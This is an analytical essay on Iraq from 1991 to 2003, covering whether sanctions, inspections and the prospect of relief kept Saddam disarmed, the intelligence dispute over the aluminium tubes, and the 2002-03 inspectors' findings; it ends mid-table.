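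This comparison is limited because most of the money arrived in the last three years before the war. That would have been ample time to make mustard gas or a crude biological agent, but a nuclear programme could have made little progress in three years, so the absence of nuclear weapons is weaker evidence that money was not the obstacle. The comparison also doesn't rule out that poverty restrained Iraq earlier. Iraq gave up its biological programme when its economy was at its worst, but Saddam could still have paid his biologists, and the ISG attributed the decision to fear of discovery.

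### Goods

The United States and its allies worked hard to stop shipments and had some successes. A multinational naval force searched more than 12,000 vessels in the northern Gulf over ten years. In 1995 Israeli intelligence alerted the Americans to 115 missile gyroscopes passing through Jordan, and a CIA team sent to Amman intercepted them. UNSCOM later recovered another batch from the bottom of the Tigris, where Iraqi officials had dumped it. Lopez and Cortright also cite the British government's dossier of September 2002, which lists failed attempts to buy vacuum tubes, fluorine gas, a magnet production line and a filament-winding machine, all with possible nuclear uses. According to the same dossier, the embargo had kept out magnesium powder and ammonium chloride, possible ingredients for rocket fuel.

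Nobody has a full list of what got through, so a list of interceptions does not show what share of the traffic was stopped. The missile engines and guidance systems did get through. Cortright and colleagues argued for containment but still wrote that it was "prudent to assume" that some illicit shipments had arrived. The commercial land crossings had no international monitoring. Trucks with approved goods stopped at the border to have their documents authenticated so that the supplier could get paid, but nobody inspected the cargo. At the Jordanian port of Aqaba, which handled much of Iraq's seaborne trade, the naval force had stopped inspecting ships in August 1994, partly because of the delay and expense. The UN hired a private company to check papers and cargo there instead.

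Iraq is not known to have tried to buy the chemicals for nerve agents in bulk, so it is unknown whether the embargo would have stopped such a purchase. The embargo may have deterred Saddam's officials because they expected an order to fail or attract attention, or they may never have wanted to place one. The purchase records cannot be used to tell which explanation is correct.

Iraq could have made mustard gas within months from materials available at home, but it didn't, so an embargo on ingredients cannot be the reason. A small biological programme would also have needed few imports, and Iraq did not restart that either. Something other than a shortage of foreign goods held Iraq back from both, and it probably discouraged nerve agents too. It is possible that Saddam thought mustard gas alone was not worth the trouble and would have gone ahead if he could have had sarin as well. But mustard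 gas had been part of his arsenal against Iran, and he was thought to place a high priority on battlefield chemical weapons.

Denial of goods more plausibly explains the absence of nuclear weapons than of other weapons, since nuclear weapons require a large specialised plant. The British dossier judged that Iraq could not produce a nuclear weapon while sanctions remained effective. In October 2002 the CIA thought Iraq was unlikely to make enough material for one on its own until the second half of the decade. However, the ISG found no concerted effort to restart the programme, so Iraq tested the embargo less than a government determined to build a bomb would have.

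The decay of Iraqi industry also made it harder to rebuild the weapons programmes. The IAEA reported in March 2003 that industrial capacity had "deteriorated substantially" at most Iraqi sites over the previous four years. Lopez and Cortright attribute this to sanctions. Sanctions did cause much of it, because factories could not easily get spare parts and staff could not train abroad, but war damage and bad management also contributed. The ISG describes the MIC of the early 1990s as financially unsound and in almost complete disarray.

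The decline was uneven, however. The chemical industry began to recover in the mid-1990s, while the nuclear programme's skills and equipment kept deteriorating. If decay had been the main obstacle to rebuilding the programmes, Iraq should have resumed making chemical weapons first.

### The risk of discovery

Cortright and colleagues argued in 2002 that inspectors disrupt weapons work just by being in the country, even when the government obstructs them. The gyroscopes thrown into the Tigris support this, because Iraq had already got them past the border. The ISG also thought that UN monitoring made secret use of civilian plants "complicated and risk laden" until the end of 1998.

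The main evidence against relying too much on the presence of inspectors is that Iraq enlarged the Al Hakam factory while UNSCOM was in the country. UNSCOM was then still mainly looking for old weapons, and long-term monitoring, with its cameras, sensors and surprise visits, had not begun or was only just starting. Within a couple of years after monitoring began, Iraq had admitted to the programme and lost the factory. This suggests that sustained monitoring of civilian sites mattered more than having inspectors in Baghdad, although Husayn Kamil's defection in 1995 also helped to expose the programme.

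There were no inspectors in Iraq for nearly four years after 1998, and Iraq still had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programme, so fear of UNSCOM inspections can't be the whole explanation. But defecting scientists, suppliers or continued American satellite and aircraft surveillance could still have exposed a programme. Saddam also knew that inspectors might come back, as they did in 2002.

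The consequences of discovery mattered at least as much as its likelihood. The ISG attributes the absence of new chemical munitions to Iraq's hope of seeing sanctions "lifted, or rendered ineffectual", or to its fear of an attack if someone found them. This also helps explain why Iraq broke the limit on missile range but did not make new chemical munitions. Iraq was allowed shorter-range missiles, so it could dispute whether one that flew 30 kilometres too far was a breach. When UNMOVIC caught it, Iraq lost the missiles. Iraq would have had no such excuse for a chemical weapons plant, and its discovery could have ended any prospect of sanctions relief or started a war.

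The pattern therefore fits the view that Saddam avoided the violations that would have harmed him most, but does not prove it. Missiles were also the area in which Iraq had kept its engineers in practice, and Saddam may have wanted missiles more than other weapons. Either reason could have led Iraq to pursue missiles alone.

### The promise of an end to sanctions

Under Resolution 687, Iraq could regain its oil trade by disarming. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, told an interviewer in 2000 that the sanctions had "sustained my operation almost for the whole time", because Iraq cooperated hoping to have them lifted. Lopez and Cortright give several examples. In 1992 Iraqi leaders told UN officials that they wanted firm assurances about lifting sanctions before accepting long-term monitoring, though they eventually accepted it without such assurances. In 1995 Ekéus and his deputy, Charles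 Duelfer, warned Iraq that sanctions would last longer unless it disclosed its past work on the nerve agent VX.

These examples are good evidence that Iraq wanted sanctions relief and would make concessions to get it, but weaker evidence that it believed relief was coming. When Iraq accepted monitoring, Russia and France proposed a Security Council statement formally noting this, but the United States and Britain blocked it. Ekéus then had to tell the Iraqis that sanctions would be lifted only if they fully complied with every disarmament demand.

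In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, undermined even that offer. She said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction, and that the evidence showed Saddam's intentions would never be peaceful. Congress later voted money for Iraqi opposition groups, $98 million according to a figure mentioned at Uppsala. Several participants there thought this took away Iraq's incentive to comply, and Iraq stopped cooperating with inspectors in 1998. In *Invisible War* (2010), the philosopher Joy Gordon argues that no American administration from 1990 on intended to lift sanctions while Saddam was in power. A reviewer for MERIP, a research group on the Middle East, found her documentation of American policy impressive but noted that she did not examine the Iraqi side from the inside.

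Washington had withdrawn the offer of sanctions relief by 1997. According to the ISG, Saddam held back for another six years because he had found another way to get that relief. By 1998 he no longer expected the Security Council to vote to lift sanctions, and he set out to wear them down until they became a "paper tiger". He used trade deals, oil allocations and publicity about the suffering of Iraqi civilians. The discovery of a weapons plant would have wrecked this campaign, so he had a reason to stay disarmed even without the Council's promise, as long as sanctions remained.

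This explanation is plausible but not certain, since it rests on what the ISG inferred about Saddam's priorities from detainees and from his conduct.

### The argument over whether sanctions worked

Before the war, few people defended the sanctions, which hawks thought too weak and the left thought cruel. *Were Sanctions Worth the Price?*, in the American magazine In These Times, describes how opinion turned after the invasion, when the New York Times editorial board and Senator John Kerry were among those arguing that sanctions had achieved their purpose without a war. Cortright and Lopez deserve some credit for arguing much the same in October 2002, before the ISG began its work.

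The 2004 article argues that sanctions and inspections depended on each other. Sanctions pushed Iraq into accepting inspectors, the inspectors destroyed the weapons, and the embargo then made them hard to replace. The first two steps are well supported. The third is sound for conventional arms but doubtful for mustard gas and small-scale biological work, which Iraq could have managed with what it had. The article treats the Al Samud II mainly as a success for the controls because Iraq gave way when UNMOVIC demanded its destruction, although Iraq had by then already supplied the missile to its forces.

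Dobbins (2004), a former American diplomat, made a similar claim for one part of the system in *'Oil for Food' Worked*. He argued that Oil-for-Food had fed Iraqis and stopped Saddam from rebuilding his weapons programmes. The ISG emphasised that Oil-for-Food had rescued the Iraqi economy and given Saddam new ways to raise illicit money. Both descriptions are accurate. The UN kept control of most of the oil revenue, but Iraq still took enough to have paid for a small weapons programme if Saddam had ordered one.

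The Uppsala summary calls Iraqi rearmament "more or less impossible" under sanctions, which goes further than the evidence allows. Ekéus and Cortright both gave opening statements at the meeting, so the summary isn't an independent endorsement. But Wallensteen and colleagues acknowledge that the arms embargo, import controls, financial controls and flight ban operated at the same time, and they list which of these mattered most as a question for future research.

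Others give more of the credit to inspections. Ekéus wrote that little remained of Iraq's weapons programme by 1998 "thanks to the work of the UN inspectors". Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, concluded after the war that inspection and monitoring had disarmed Iraq and deterred it from rearming, though he added that military, political and economic pressure had backed them. Both men accept that inspectors needed that pressure to do their work, so their accounts are largely compatible with Lopez and Cortright's.

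Braut-Hegghammer gives more weight to decisions inside Iraq. If Saddam's government destroyed its weapons and disbanded its programmes in 1991, it did most of the disarming itself. In that case, the controls still mattered because Saddam was responding to them, but their effect depended on how he judged his interests, and another ruler might have responded differently. Her cheater's dilemma also suggests a flaw in the reward for disarming, which gave Iraq a reason to have no weapons but no reason to admit what it had once had.

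Whether the controls were effective also depends on how much they harmed Iraqi civilians, and the best-known figures on this were wrong. In 1999 a large survey by Unicef and the Iraqi government indicated that the death rate among young children had roughly doubled in central and southern Iraq. Unicef's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if earlier progress had continued. The demographer Tim Dyson at first accepted the survey, and his *On the Death Toll in Iraq since 1990* (2006) estimated 670,000 to 880,000 excess child deaths up to 2003. *New evidence on child mortality in Iraq* (Dyson 2009) explained that he had changed his mind because two newer surveys showed no sharp rise. After a third survey, *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli 2017) put the rate in the late 1990s at about 40 deaths per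 1,000 births, against more than 130 in the 1999 survey, and concluded that Saddam's government had rigged the earlier data. It found only a slight rise in 1991. Even Lopez and Cortright wrote of hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths, so the controls now look considerably less deadly than they believed. The controls were still not harmless. Child mortality in neighbouring countries kept falling while Iraq's hardly improved, though Iraq's progress had slowed before sanctions began. Sanctions also impoverished the middle class and delayed repairs to the water system. Gordon describes water purifiers that did little good because the pipes were on the list of suspect dual-use goods.

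### Whether the controls could have lasted

Support for sanctions weakened because people believed, rightly or wrongly, that they were killing huge numbers of children. In *Regime Strategic Intent* the ISG judged that by the end of 1999 Iraq was "within striking distance" of a de facto end to sanctions on both its oil exports and its imports. Participants at Uppsala recalled that flights to Iraq had resumed by then. In August 2001 Iraq's foreign minister claimed on television that the sanctions effort had collapsed.

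He had strong reasons to exaggerate, and the ISG's judgement is also open to question. Cortright and colleagues cite investigations from around 2002 which indicated that the UN still controlled about 85 per cent of Iraq's oil revenue. Sanctions were therefore far from over, but the share of revenue outside UN control was growing. A pipeline to Syria, reopened outside UN control, may have carried as much as 250,000 barrels a day. In February 2001 Syria assured Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, that the UN would get control of the revenue, but Syria did not keep that promise.

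Kenneth Pollack, an American analyst who had supported the war, argued in January 2004 that containment "would not have lasted much longer". Lopez and Cortright replied that containment had already recovered, because the rules of May 2002 had removed the main humanitarian objection. To win support for those rules, the United States released contracts with Russian, Chinese and French suppliers that it had been holding up. Lopez and Cortright thought the resulting system "could have been sustained indefinitely".

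Ten months of experience is too little to support this conclusion. The new rules united the Security Council, but they did little about smuggling through Iraq's neighbours. In 2002, Cortright and colleagues had proposed tackling it with X-ray scanners at the border that could check a container a minute, international customs teams, renewed naval inspections at Aqaba and UN control of the Syrian pipeline. The technology existed, but the neighbours had so far refused border monitoring because they profited from the trade. Their cooperation would have required incentives, such as aid and replacement oil for Jordan, or Syria's removal from the American list of states that sponsor terrorism. If Syria still refused, Cortright and colleagues were prepared to see the pipeline bombed.

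Britain and the United States closed one gap in the sanctions, Iraq's oil surcharges, through the 661 Committee, which they could do without help from Iraq's neighbours. The Syrian trade depended on Syria's consent and continued until the invasion.

The controls could have worked up to 2003 and still have been close to failing. Saddam stayed disarmed partly because he expected to gain from waiting for sanctions to end. Once they had collapsed, he would have had oil money, access to suppliers and much less to lose, and the ISG thought he would then have rebuilt his weapons programmes. The ISG may be wrong, but the twelve years of restraint are poor evidence against its view because sanctions were in place throughout.

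A formal end to sanctions would have raised a similar difficulty. Under resolution 687, the weapons ban and monitoring were to continue after Iraq regained its oil trade. But if Iraq tolerated inspectors because it hoped for relief, the Council would have lost that leverage once it granted relief, and would then have had to rely on the threat of new sanctions or force. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 while an American army was gathering nearby, and it is hard to see how the Council would have kept them there after that army left.

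## How agencies read purchases and satellite images before the war

American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programmes. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the CIA produced the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Iraq on 1 October 2002, and an unclassified document based on it came out three days later. The agencies were right that Iraq had missiles beyond the permitted range, but wrong about its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. After the inspectors left in 1998, the agencies had few ways of seeing inside Iraqi factories, so they relied heavily on satellite images and on what Iraq tried to buy abroad.

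### What the estimate concluded

The opening of the estimate, titled *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), contains a frank admission: "We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD programs." The agencies still reached firm conclusions:

| Weapons | Main judgement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq had restarted its programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade, though not before 2007 to 2009 | Moderate |
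| Biological | Iraq had biological weapons, and most parts of its programme were larger and more advanced than before the 1991 war | High |
| Chemical | Iraq had resumed production and probably had a stockpile of up to 500 metric tons | High that it had such weapons |

A presidential commission reviewed these judgements after the war, and its *Case Study* of Iraq describes how the agencies had grown more certain. They had earlier judged that Iraq could have biological weapons, but in their 2002 estimate they concluded that it did, mainly because of a single informant. In 1997 they had found no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, and in December 2000 they still thought it had taken no major steps to do so. They began to change their minds in March 2001, when reports arrived that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes.

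The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) was the only agency to reject the estimate's main nuclear judgement. It wrote that the evidence "indicates, at most, a limited Iraqi nuclear reconstitution effort". INR also found the tubes poorly suited to enriching uranium and thought they were far more likely meant for artillery rockets. After the estimate came out, INR still saw no compelling reason to believe that Iraq had begun the five to seven years of work needed to make the material for a bomb.

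The Department of Energy, the US government's main source of nuclear expertise, agreed with INR that the tubes were probably for rockets. But it still judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, citing other purchases, the regrouping of nuclear scientists and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The commission thought this other evidence was far too thin to support that conclusion. One of the department's analysts told the commission that "DOE didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting".

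Nearly all the agencies agreed about the nuclear programme, but the one that knew most about enrichment had rejected the piece of evidence that most of the others called "compelling".

### An order for 60,000 tubes

*Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003) traced the purchase through interviews with the traders who handled it. In 2000 the MIC secretly asked a Baghdad trader for 60,000 tubes at about $15 each. The trader went to a company in Jordan, which advertised for a manufacturer. An Australian dealer said his staff found the advertisement on an aluminium industry website. He placed the order with a Chinese factory near Hong Kong.

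The factory had trouble making the tubes and had finished only about 2,000 by May 2001, when it shipped them to Jordan. By then Australian intelligence had learned of the order and the United States had protested to China. Jordanian authorities seized the container when it arrived. The buyer in Jordan had told the dealer that the tubes would become flanges and pulleys for cars in Canada. National Review printed another account, in which the Iraqi agent claimed they were for race car components in Lebanon.

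UN rules barred Iraq from importing tubes this strong outside the UN's own procedures, whatever their purpose, so the United States and Jordan had good grounds to stop the shipment. Iraq kept trying to buy similar tubes elsewhere, and sought more than 100,000 in all.

### The case for centrifuges

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a tube called a rotor. The rotor must be very strong because it spins fast enough to make the heavier atoms collect near its wall. Each machine enriches only a little uranium, so a weapons programme needs thousands of them connected by pipes.

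The seized tubes were made of 7075-T6, a strong, heat-treated aluminium alloy that could survive such speeds. The CIA's leading analyst on the tubes, who had worked on American centrifuges until 1985, compared them with two old designs that used aluminium rotors, the American Beams centrifuge of the 1940s and the Soviet Zippe centrifuge developed soon afterwards. The CIA found the tubes similar in size to both. It also took the size of the order as a sign of mass production, and estimated that Iraq would need 25,000 machines to make enough uranium for two bombs a year.

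These designs were far worse than the centrifuges Iraq had been developing by 1991. The CIA replied that Iraq would build what it could, and that old designs with aluminium rotors were the only ones it had ever built without extensive foreign help. This argument is reasonable, since the German engineers who had helped with the better designs were gone.

The CIA also relied on the army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's specialists on conventional weapons, who wrongly said that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, which would have left centrifuges as the obvious explanation. The commission's *Case Study* lists fourteen countries, including Russia and Switzerland, that use the same alloy in rockets. The center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own 81 mm rocket, although the Department of Energy had published them within the government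 in August 2001.

Iraq had copied that rocket, the Nasser 81, from an Italian one called the Medusa. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested finding the Medusa's exact specifications to see whether the tubes matched. The CIA refused on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

### The case for rockets

The Department of Energy's experts agreed that somebody could make centrifuges from the tubes, but they thought it unlikely that Iraq meant to. The main features of the tubes compare with the two uses as follows:

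| Feature | Tubes Iraq ordered | Iraq's 81 mm rocket | Zippe centrifuge rotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alloy | 7075-T6 | 7075-T6 | A weaker aluminium alloy |
| Outer diameter | 81 mm | 81 mm | Published examples from about 58 to 100 mm |
| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm before finishing | Under about 400 mm at this diameter |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | About 0.3 mm at first, later about 1 mm |
| Coating | Anodised | Anodising protects against corrosion | None |

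The alloy and diameter suited both rockets and centrifuge rotors reasonably well, so they did not show which use Iraq intended. The length, wall thickness and coating were much better evidence. To make rotors, Iraq would have had to cut each tube, machine away about two-thirds of its wall and probably strip off the coating it had paid for. The tubes were already the right size for rockets. According to Leading to War, a compilation of pre-war claims and evidence, the Department of Energy's experts consulted Gernot Zippe and concluded that the tubes did not match his centrifuge design.

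The CIA disputed part of this comparison. It read one document on Zippe's work as allowing walls up to 2.8 mm thick, and pointed out that Iraq's own Beams rotors had walls more than 3 mm thick. The Department of Energy answered that the Beams design had never worked beyond a pilot plant. Iraq had abandoned it in 1989 without putting any uranium gas into its machines.

The centrifuge argument also changed when experts questioned it. According to Albright, the CIA analyst first assumed that Iraq could use the tubes after little more than shortening them. His calculation matched the weight of a Zippe rotor, but Department of Energy experts noticed he had left out the end caps and an internal baffle. He added these and reduced the wall thickness from 3.3 mm to 1 mm to bring the weight back down. His critics came to think he was designing a centrifuge around the tubes when he should have been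 asking what they were for.

The quantity of tubes also fit rockets better than centrifuges. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that rotors of this diameter could enrich uranium, but not well. Iraq's best centrifuge before 1991 had done four to five times as much work. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges built with these tubes to make one bomb a year. It was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, far more centrifuges than any country secretly developing a bomb had ever run. A rocket factory, however, could easily use tens of thousands of tubes. After the 1991 war Iraq had declared a stock of 160,000 tubes of the same alloy and dimensions, and by 1998 rocket production and spoilage had reduced it to about 50,000.

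Each centrifuge would also have needed two bearings, two end caps and an outer casing. Albright notes that nobody detected Iraq trying to buy such parts in large numbers. This is some evidence that Iraq was not seeking them, because its buyers had not been very careful and had let a trading company advertise for the tubes on the internet.

By 2002 the debate had moved to tolerances, the permitted variations in a part's size. Iraq's later orders had tighter tolerances than the shipment seized in Jordan, and the CIA argued that no simple rocket needed such precision. The Department of Energy found the tolerances odd for both rockets and centrifuges. They were looser than Iraq's earlier centrifuge specifications, and Iraq would have had little reason to pay for a precise surface that it then had to machine away to make centrifuges. The department added that inexperienced engineers often set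 needlessly tight tolerances when they copy another design.

The CIA also thought Iraq was paying a suspiciously high price, up to $17.50 a tube, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for tubes without the tight tolerances. Tests of the tubes' strength were less conclusive. A contractor spun one successfully at 60,000 revolutions per minute, but tests at higher speeds in January 2003 seemed at first to show that the tubes were too weak. The CIA blamed the test equipment, and the contractor issued a correction that the Department of Energy did not accept. Even a clear success would only have confirmed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, which all the agencies already accepted.

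From the summer of 2001, the IAEA doubted that Iraq wanted the aluminium tubes for centrifuges, partly because its inspectors had seen thousands of identical tubes in Iraq during the 1990s. After returning to Iraq in late 2002, it too concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. British intelligence thought that Iraq could adapt the tubes for centrifuges but had no definitive evidence that it planned to.

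Albright blames the agencies' use of a vote to settle the dispute in the estimate. Roughly ten agencies had one vote each, and most had no expertise in centrifuges. He also asks whether some voted in line with the Bush administration, whose senior officials had already spoken publicly about the tubes. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the agencies' judgements, and blamed poor analysis.

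### What the search found about the tubes

*Nuclear*, the Iraq Survey Group's chapter on the nuclear programme, concludes that rockets best explain Iraq's interest in the tubes. The group's analysts questioned the heads of the old nuclear weapons and centrifuge programmes as well as the rocket engineers, and none admitted to any other purpose. They had reason to deny a nuclear purpose, but Iraqi engineering drawings and captured papers support much of what they said.

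The tight tolerances came from a committee that Huwaysh, the head of the MIC, set up in 2000 because the rockets were inaccurate. Its members thought differences in weight between rockets were partly to blame. Drawings from 1993 and 1997 allowed the tube's outer diameter to vary by 0.2 mm in either direction. The committee allowed 0.1 mm below the target and nothing above it. It also cut the permitted variation in the finished tube's weight from 150 grams to 30.

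Huwaysh wanted quick results, so the engineers tightened the specifications without studying why the rockets missed, and some did it to look effective. The production engineer asked for walls twice as even as he needed because he feared having to pay for any tubes that the army's inspectors rejected. These explanations are more convincing than the one from the committee's chairman, who said that one aim was to return to the Italian design. The Italian rocket allowed a variation of 0.4 mm in outer diameter, four times as much as the committee did.

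The coating was meant to prevent corrosion. Iraq had bought uncoated tubes from Germany in the 1980s and stored them outdoors, where they corroded. Huwaysh was reportedly furious when he saw them on a visit in 1998, and the engineers then asked for anodised tubes and careful packing.

Some of the evidence fits poorly with the rocket explanation. In 2002 Iraq began making its own tubes with looser tolerances, and its army approved them in January 2003 after successful flight tests. Yet the MIC was still negotiating for high-specification tubes from a company in Syria when the war started. The Iraq Survey Group attributed this to bureaucratic momentum, the high cost of home production and fear of Huwaysh. The flight tests suggest that the rockets never needed such precise tubes. But that doesn't make it more likely that the imported tubes were meant for centrifuges, because they would still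 have had the wrong length and thickness for rotors.

The ISG also investigated a foreign intelligence report that someone had asked a supplier about 84 mm tubes, which would not have fitted the rocket launcher, but could not establish that Iraq was behind the inquiry. Iraq already had 500 tons of 120 mm shafts in the same alloy, from which it could have made wider tubes.

### Magnets, carbon fibre and machine tools

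The estimate cited other dual-use purchases as signs of a centrifuge programme, and of these the magnets were the hardest to judge. Some centrifuges use ring magnets to support the rotor, and the production lines that Iraq tried to buy from Romania could have made magnets in a suitable range of weights. Iraq said the magnets were for missiles and field telephones. The ISG could not refute this, and the agencies' own sources before the war had also linked the planned factory to missiles. Many of the factory's staff came from a programme that had used a different enrichment method, not from Iraq's old centrifuge programme, as the agencies wrote in the estimate.

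Measurements are more useful for judging the carbon fibre work. Iraq had used carbon fibre for its best centrifuge rotors before 1991, and in 2001 and 2002 the MIC was building equipment to wind the fibre into tubes. The smallest tube the machines could make was 500 mm across, which was the right size for the Al Fat'h missile but much wider than Iraq's old rotors, at about 145 mm. The work would still have taught Iraqi engineers skills they could have used in a later centrifuge programme.

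Iraq also ordered a machine for balancing rotating parts but did not receive it. UN controls covered machines that could balance parts of 0.9 to 23 kilograms at more than 5,000 revolutions per minute. Iraq's machine was for parts of up to 750 kilograms at 3,000 revolutions per minute, which is more useful for turbines and pumps. Still, the money for the order came from the atomic energy commission's budget, and a former nuclear weapons scientist asked what the machine could do. The ISG never found out why the MIC had not used its own funds.

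Uranium would have been better evidence than any of these goods, because it has far fewer innocent uses. Reports from a foreign intelligence service described an agreement for Niger to sell Iraq 500 tons of it. The documents behind those reports were forged, and one gave the wrong day of the week for a meeting, Wednesday instead of Friday. The CIA could have obtained copies in October 2002 but did not properly examine them for months. The ISG found evidence of only one offer of uranium to Iraq after 1991, which a Ugandan businessman made in 2001. Iraq's embassy in Nairobi turned him down because of the sanctions.

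### Activity seen from above

Satellite images raised a similar difficulty. In late 2000, analysts noticed construction at Al-Tahadi, the planned site of the magnet factory. The images showed buildings that could have held a production line, but not whether the magnets would go into missiles or centrifuges. The commission's *Case Study* concludes that images gave little help in determining the purpose of such work.

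Analysts also suspected from satellite images that Iraq was storing or moving chemical weapons at several ammunition depots, especially Musayyib. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group reviewed 24 ammunition supply points and found innocent explanations for this activity.

Armies also use trucks, guards and earthworks to handle ordinary ammunition, so an analyst would need to see something that an ordinary depot lacked to conclude that a depot held chemical weapons. A decontamination vehicle might qualify, but from above it is easy to mistake a water tanker or fire engine for one. More pictures of the same kind of vehicle would make the evidence seem stronger without correcting the mistake.

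### What secrecy could show

Secrecy made these purchases look more alarming than they were. Iraq bought the tubes through middlemen, and the Jordanian company lied about their use. This secrecy was good evidence that Iraq was breaking sanctions, but little evidence of whether the tubes were for rockets or centrifuges, because the embargo forced Iraq to hide purchases for either. Some civilian goods also entered Iraq outside the UN's procedures.

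A clue is more useful the more its likelihood differs between two explanations. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Iraq would have hidden 95 per cent of its nuclear purchases and 90 per cent of its rocket purchases. An analyst who first thought the two uses equally likely should then raise the chance of a nuclear purpose from 50 per cent to about 51 after learning that a purchase was secret. The tubes' dimensions were a much better clue. A tube for an 81 mm rocket had to match the rocket's diameter, length and wall thickness. A centrifuge tube would have matched all three only by an unlikely coincidence, unless Iraq had chosen the rocket as a disguise.

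The CIA called Iraq's claim that the tubes were for rockets a likely "cover story". But Iraq would have said this whether or not it was true, so the claim should not have counted as evidence either way. Ja'far, the former head of the nuclear weapons programme, told the Iraq Survey Group that such a cover would have been of little use because Iraq had trouble importing anything.

Secrecy had probably been a better clue in the 1980s, when Iraq could buy conventional arms and industrial goods openly from many countries, so a hidden purchase was more suspicious. After the embargo began in August 1990, Iraq had to hide ordinary purchases as well.

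### Why analysts could not ignore the purchases

The agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a coordinated programme. After that war they learned that Iraq had been trying several ways of enriching uranium and was much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected. In 2002 some analysts worried that they were about to underestimate Iraq again.

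That earlier programme had relied heavily on imported dual-use goods. One German company sold Iraq nine machines for shaping metal tubes, of a type that can make centrifuge rotors. When UN inspectors listed eight of the machines in 1993, Iraqi officials said they had been used to make rockets. The factory that later worked on the 81 mm rocket had made centrifuge parts before 1991. An analyst who knew this history had good reason not to accept a rocket explanation on Iraq's word alone.

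Missing a nuclear programme could also do far more harm than investigating a harmless order. That was a strong reason to watch the purchases, seize the tubes and press for inspections, even if a nuclear purpose was unlikely. But the damage a bomb could do has no bearing on what the tubes were for, so it did not justify calling them "compelling evidence". The CIA could have told policymakers that Iraq was illegally buying tubes that exactly fitted its rockets and would need extensive machining to make even poor centrifuges.

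## Why agencies discounted the inspectors' findings

When the American agencies wrote their estimate in October 2002, no UN inspector had worked in Iraq for almost four years. Inspectors returned on 27 November and could check the agencies' claims on the ground until they left on 18 March 2003. They found no stockpile of chemical or biological weapons and no sign of a nuclear weapons programme, but the CIA hardly changed its mind. According to the presidential commission's *Case Study*, a CIA paper of February 2003 still listed 21 biological agents that Iraq could use against the coalition.

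### What the inspectors told the Security Council

Hans Blix reported to the Council for UNMOVIC, and IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei reported for his agency. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* gives the final totals. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which no inspector had visited before. The IAEA carried out 237 inspections at 148 sites, including 27 new ones.

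Iraq gave these inspectors much better access than it had given UNSCOM. Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, reported that his teams arrived without notice, that Iraq almost always let them in promptly, and that he had seen no convincing evidence that the Iraqis knew they were coming. At sites that UNSCOM had inspected, the teams recorded each building's function and contents, checked the old tags and took samples. By then they had collected more than 300 chemical and biological samples and screened three-quarters of them, and the results matched Iraq's declarations.

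Apart from missiles and missile equipment that Iraq had declared, the prohibited items the inspectors found were mostly small or old. They included 14 empty rocket warheads designed for chemical agent, a litre or less of a mustard gas ingredient, and a box of about 3,000 pages in a scientist's home. Many of the pages were about enriching uranium with lasers, which Iraq had worked on before 1991.

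Such finds were hard to interpret. Some of the warheads lay in a fairly new bunker, so someone had moved them there at a time when Iraq was supposed to have no such munitions. Iraq said it had overlooked them since 1991. Blix (2003), in *An Update on Inspection*, told the Council on 27 January that this could be true, but the warheads could also be "the tip of a submerged iceberg".

That briefing was Blix's most critical. He said Iraq was giving inspectors access but not explaining what had happened to its old weapons, and that most of the 12,000-page declaration it had submitted in December reprinted earlier documents. His report of 7 March, *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (Blix, 2003), was more favourable. It described a series of Iraqi initiatives since late January, though he could not yet say how many open questions they would settle. Iraq had destroyed 34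 Al Samud II missiles. Inspectors looking for mobile weapons laboratories had found food-testing vehicles and containers of seed-processing equipment, and searches with ground-penetrating radar had found no underground weapons plant. He expected the remaining disarmament work to take months.

The nuclear findings were firmer. On 27 January, in the IAEA statement *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, ElBaradei reported that inspectors had visited every building that satellite images showed to be new or altered since 1998 and had identified no prohibited nuclear work in any of them. By 7 March, the IAEA's radiation survey team had driven some 2,000 kilometres in three weeks. In an update to the Council that day, ElBaradei reported "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme and rejected the claims about the aluminium tubes and uranium from Niger.

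Interviews were the weakest part of the inspections. UNMOVIC asked to see 54 Iraqi scientists in private but saw only 14. Many of the scientists insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on taping the conversation. Iraq at first named about 400 people from its old chemical, biological and missile programmes, whereas UNSCOM had known of more than 3,500. The inspectors also had to leave before they could question the people who had destroyed Iraq's anthrax. More interviews might not have settled what happened to the anthrax, since the team responsible kept lying about it for months after Saddam fell.

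### From "unaccounted for" to "hidden"

Blix gave the Council several examples on 27 January of weapons and materials whose fate Iraq had not explained:

| Item | Where the gap came from |
|---|---|
| 6,500 chemical bombs, which would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent | Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 bombs in the war with Iran, but an air force document recorded only 13,000 |
| Anthrax | Iraq declared about 8,500 litres but had no convincing evidence that it had destroyed them; it also left out of its new declaration 650 kg of growth media, enough to make about 5,000 litres |
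| The nerve agent VX | Iraq declared a few tonnes of poor quality, but one of its own documents indicated that it had made purer agent, and questions remained about the precursors |

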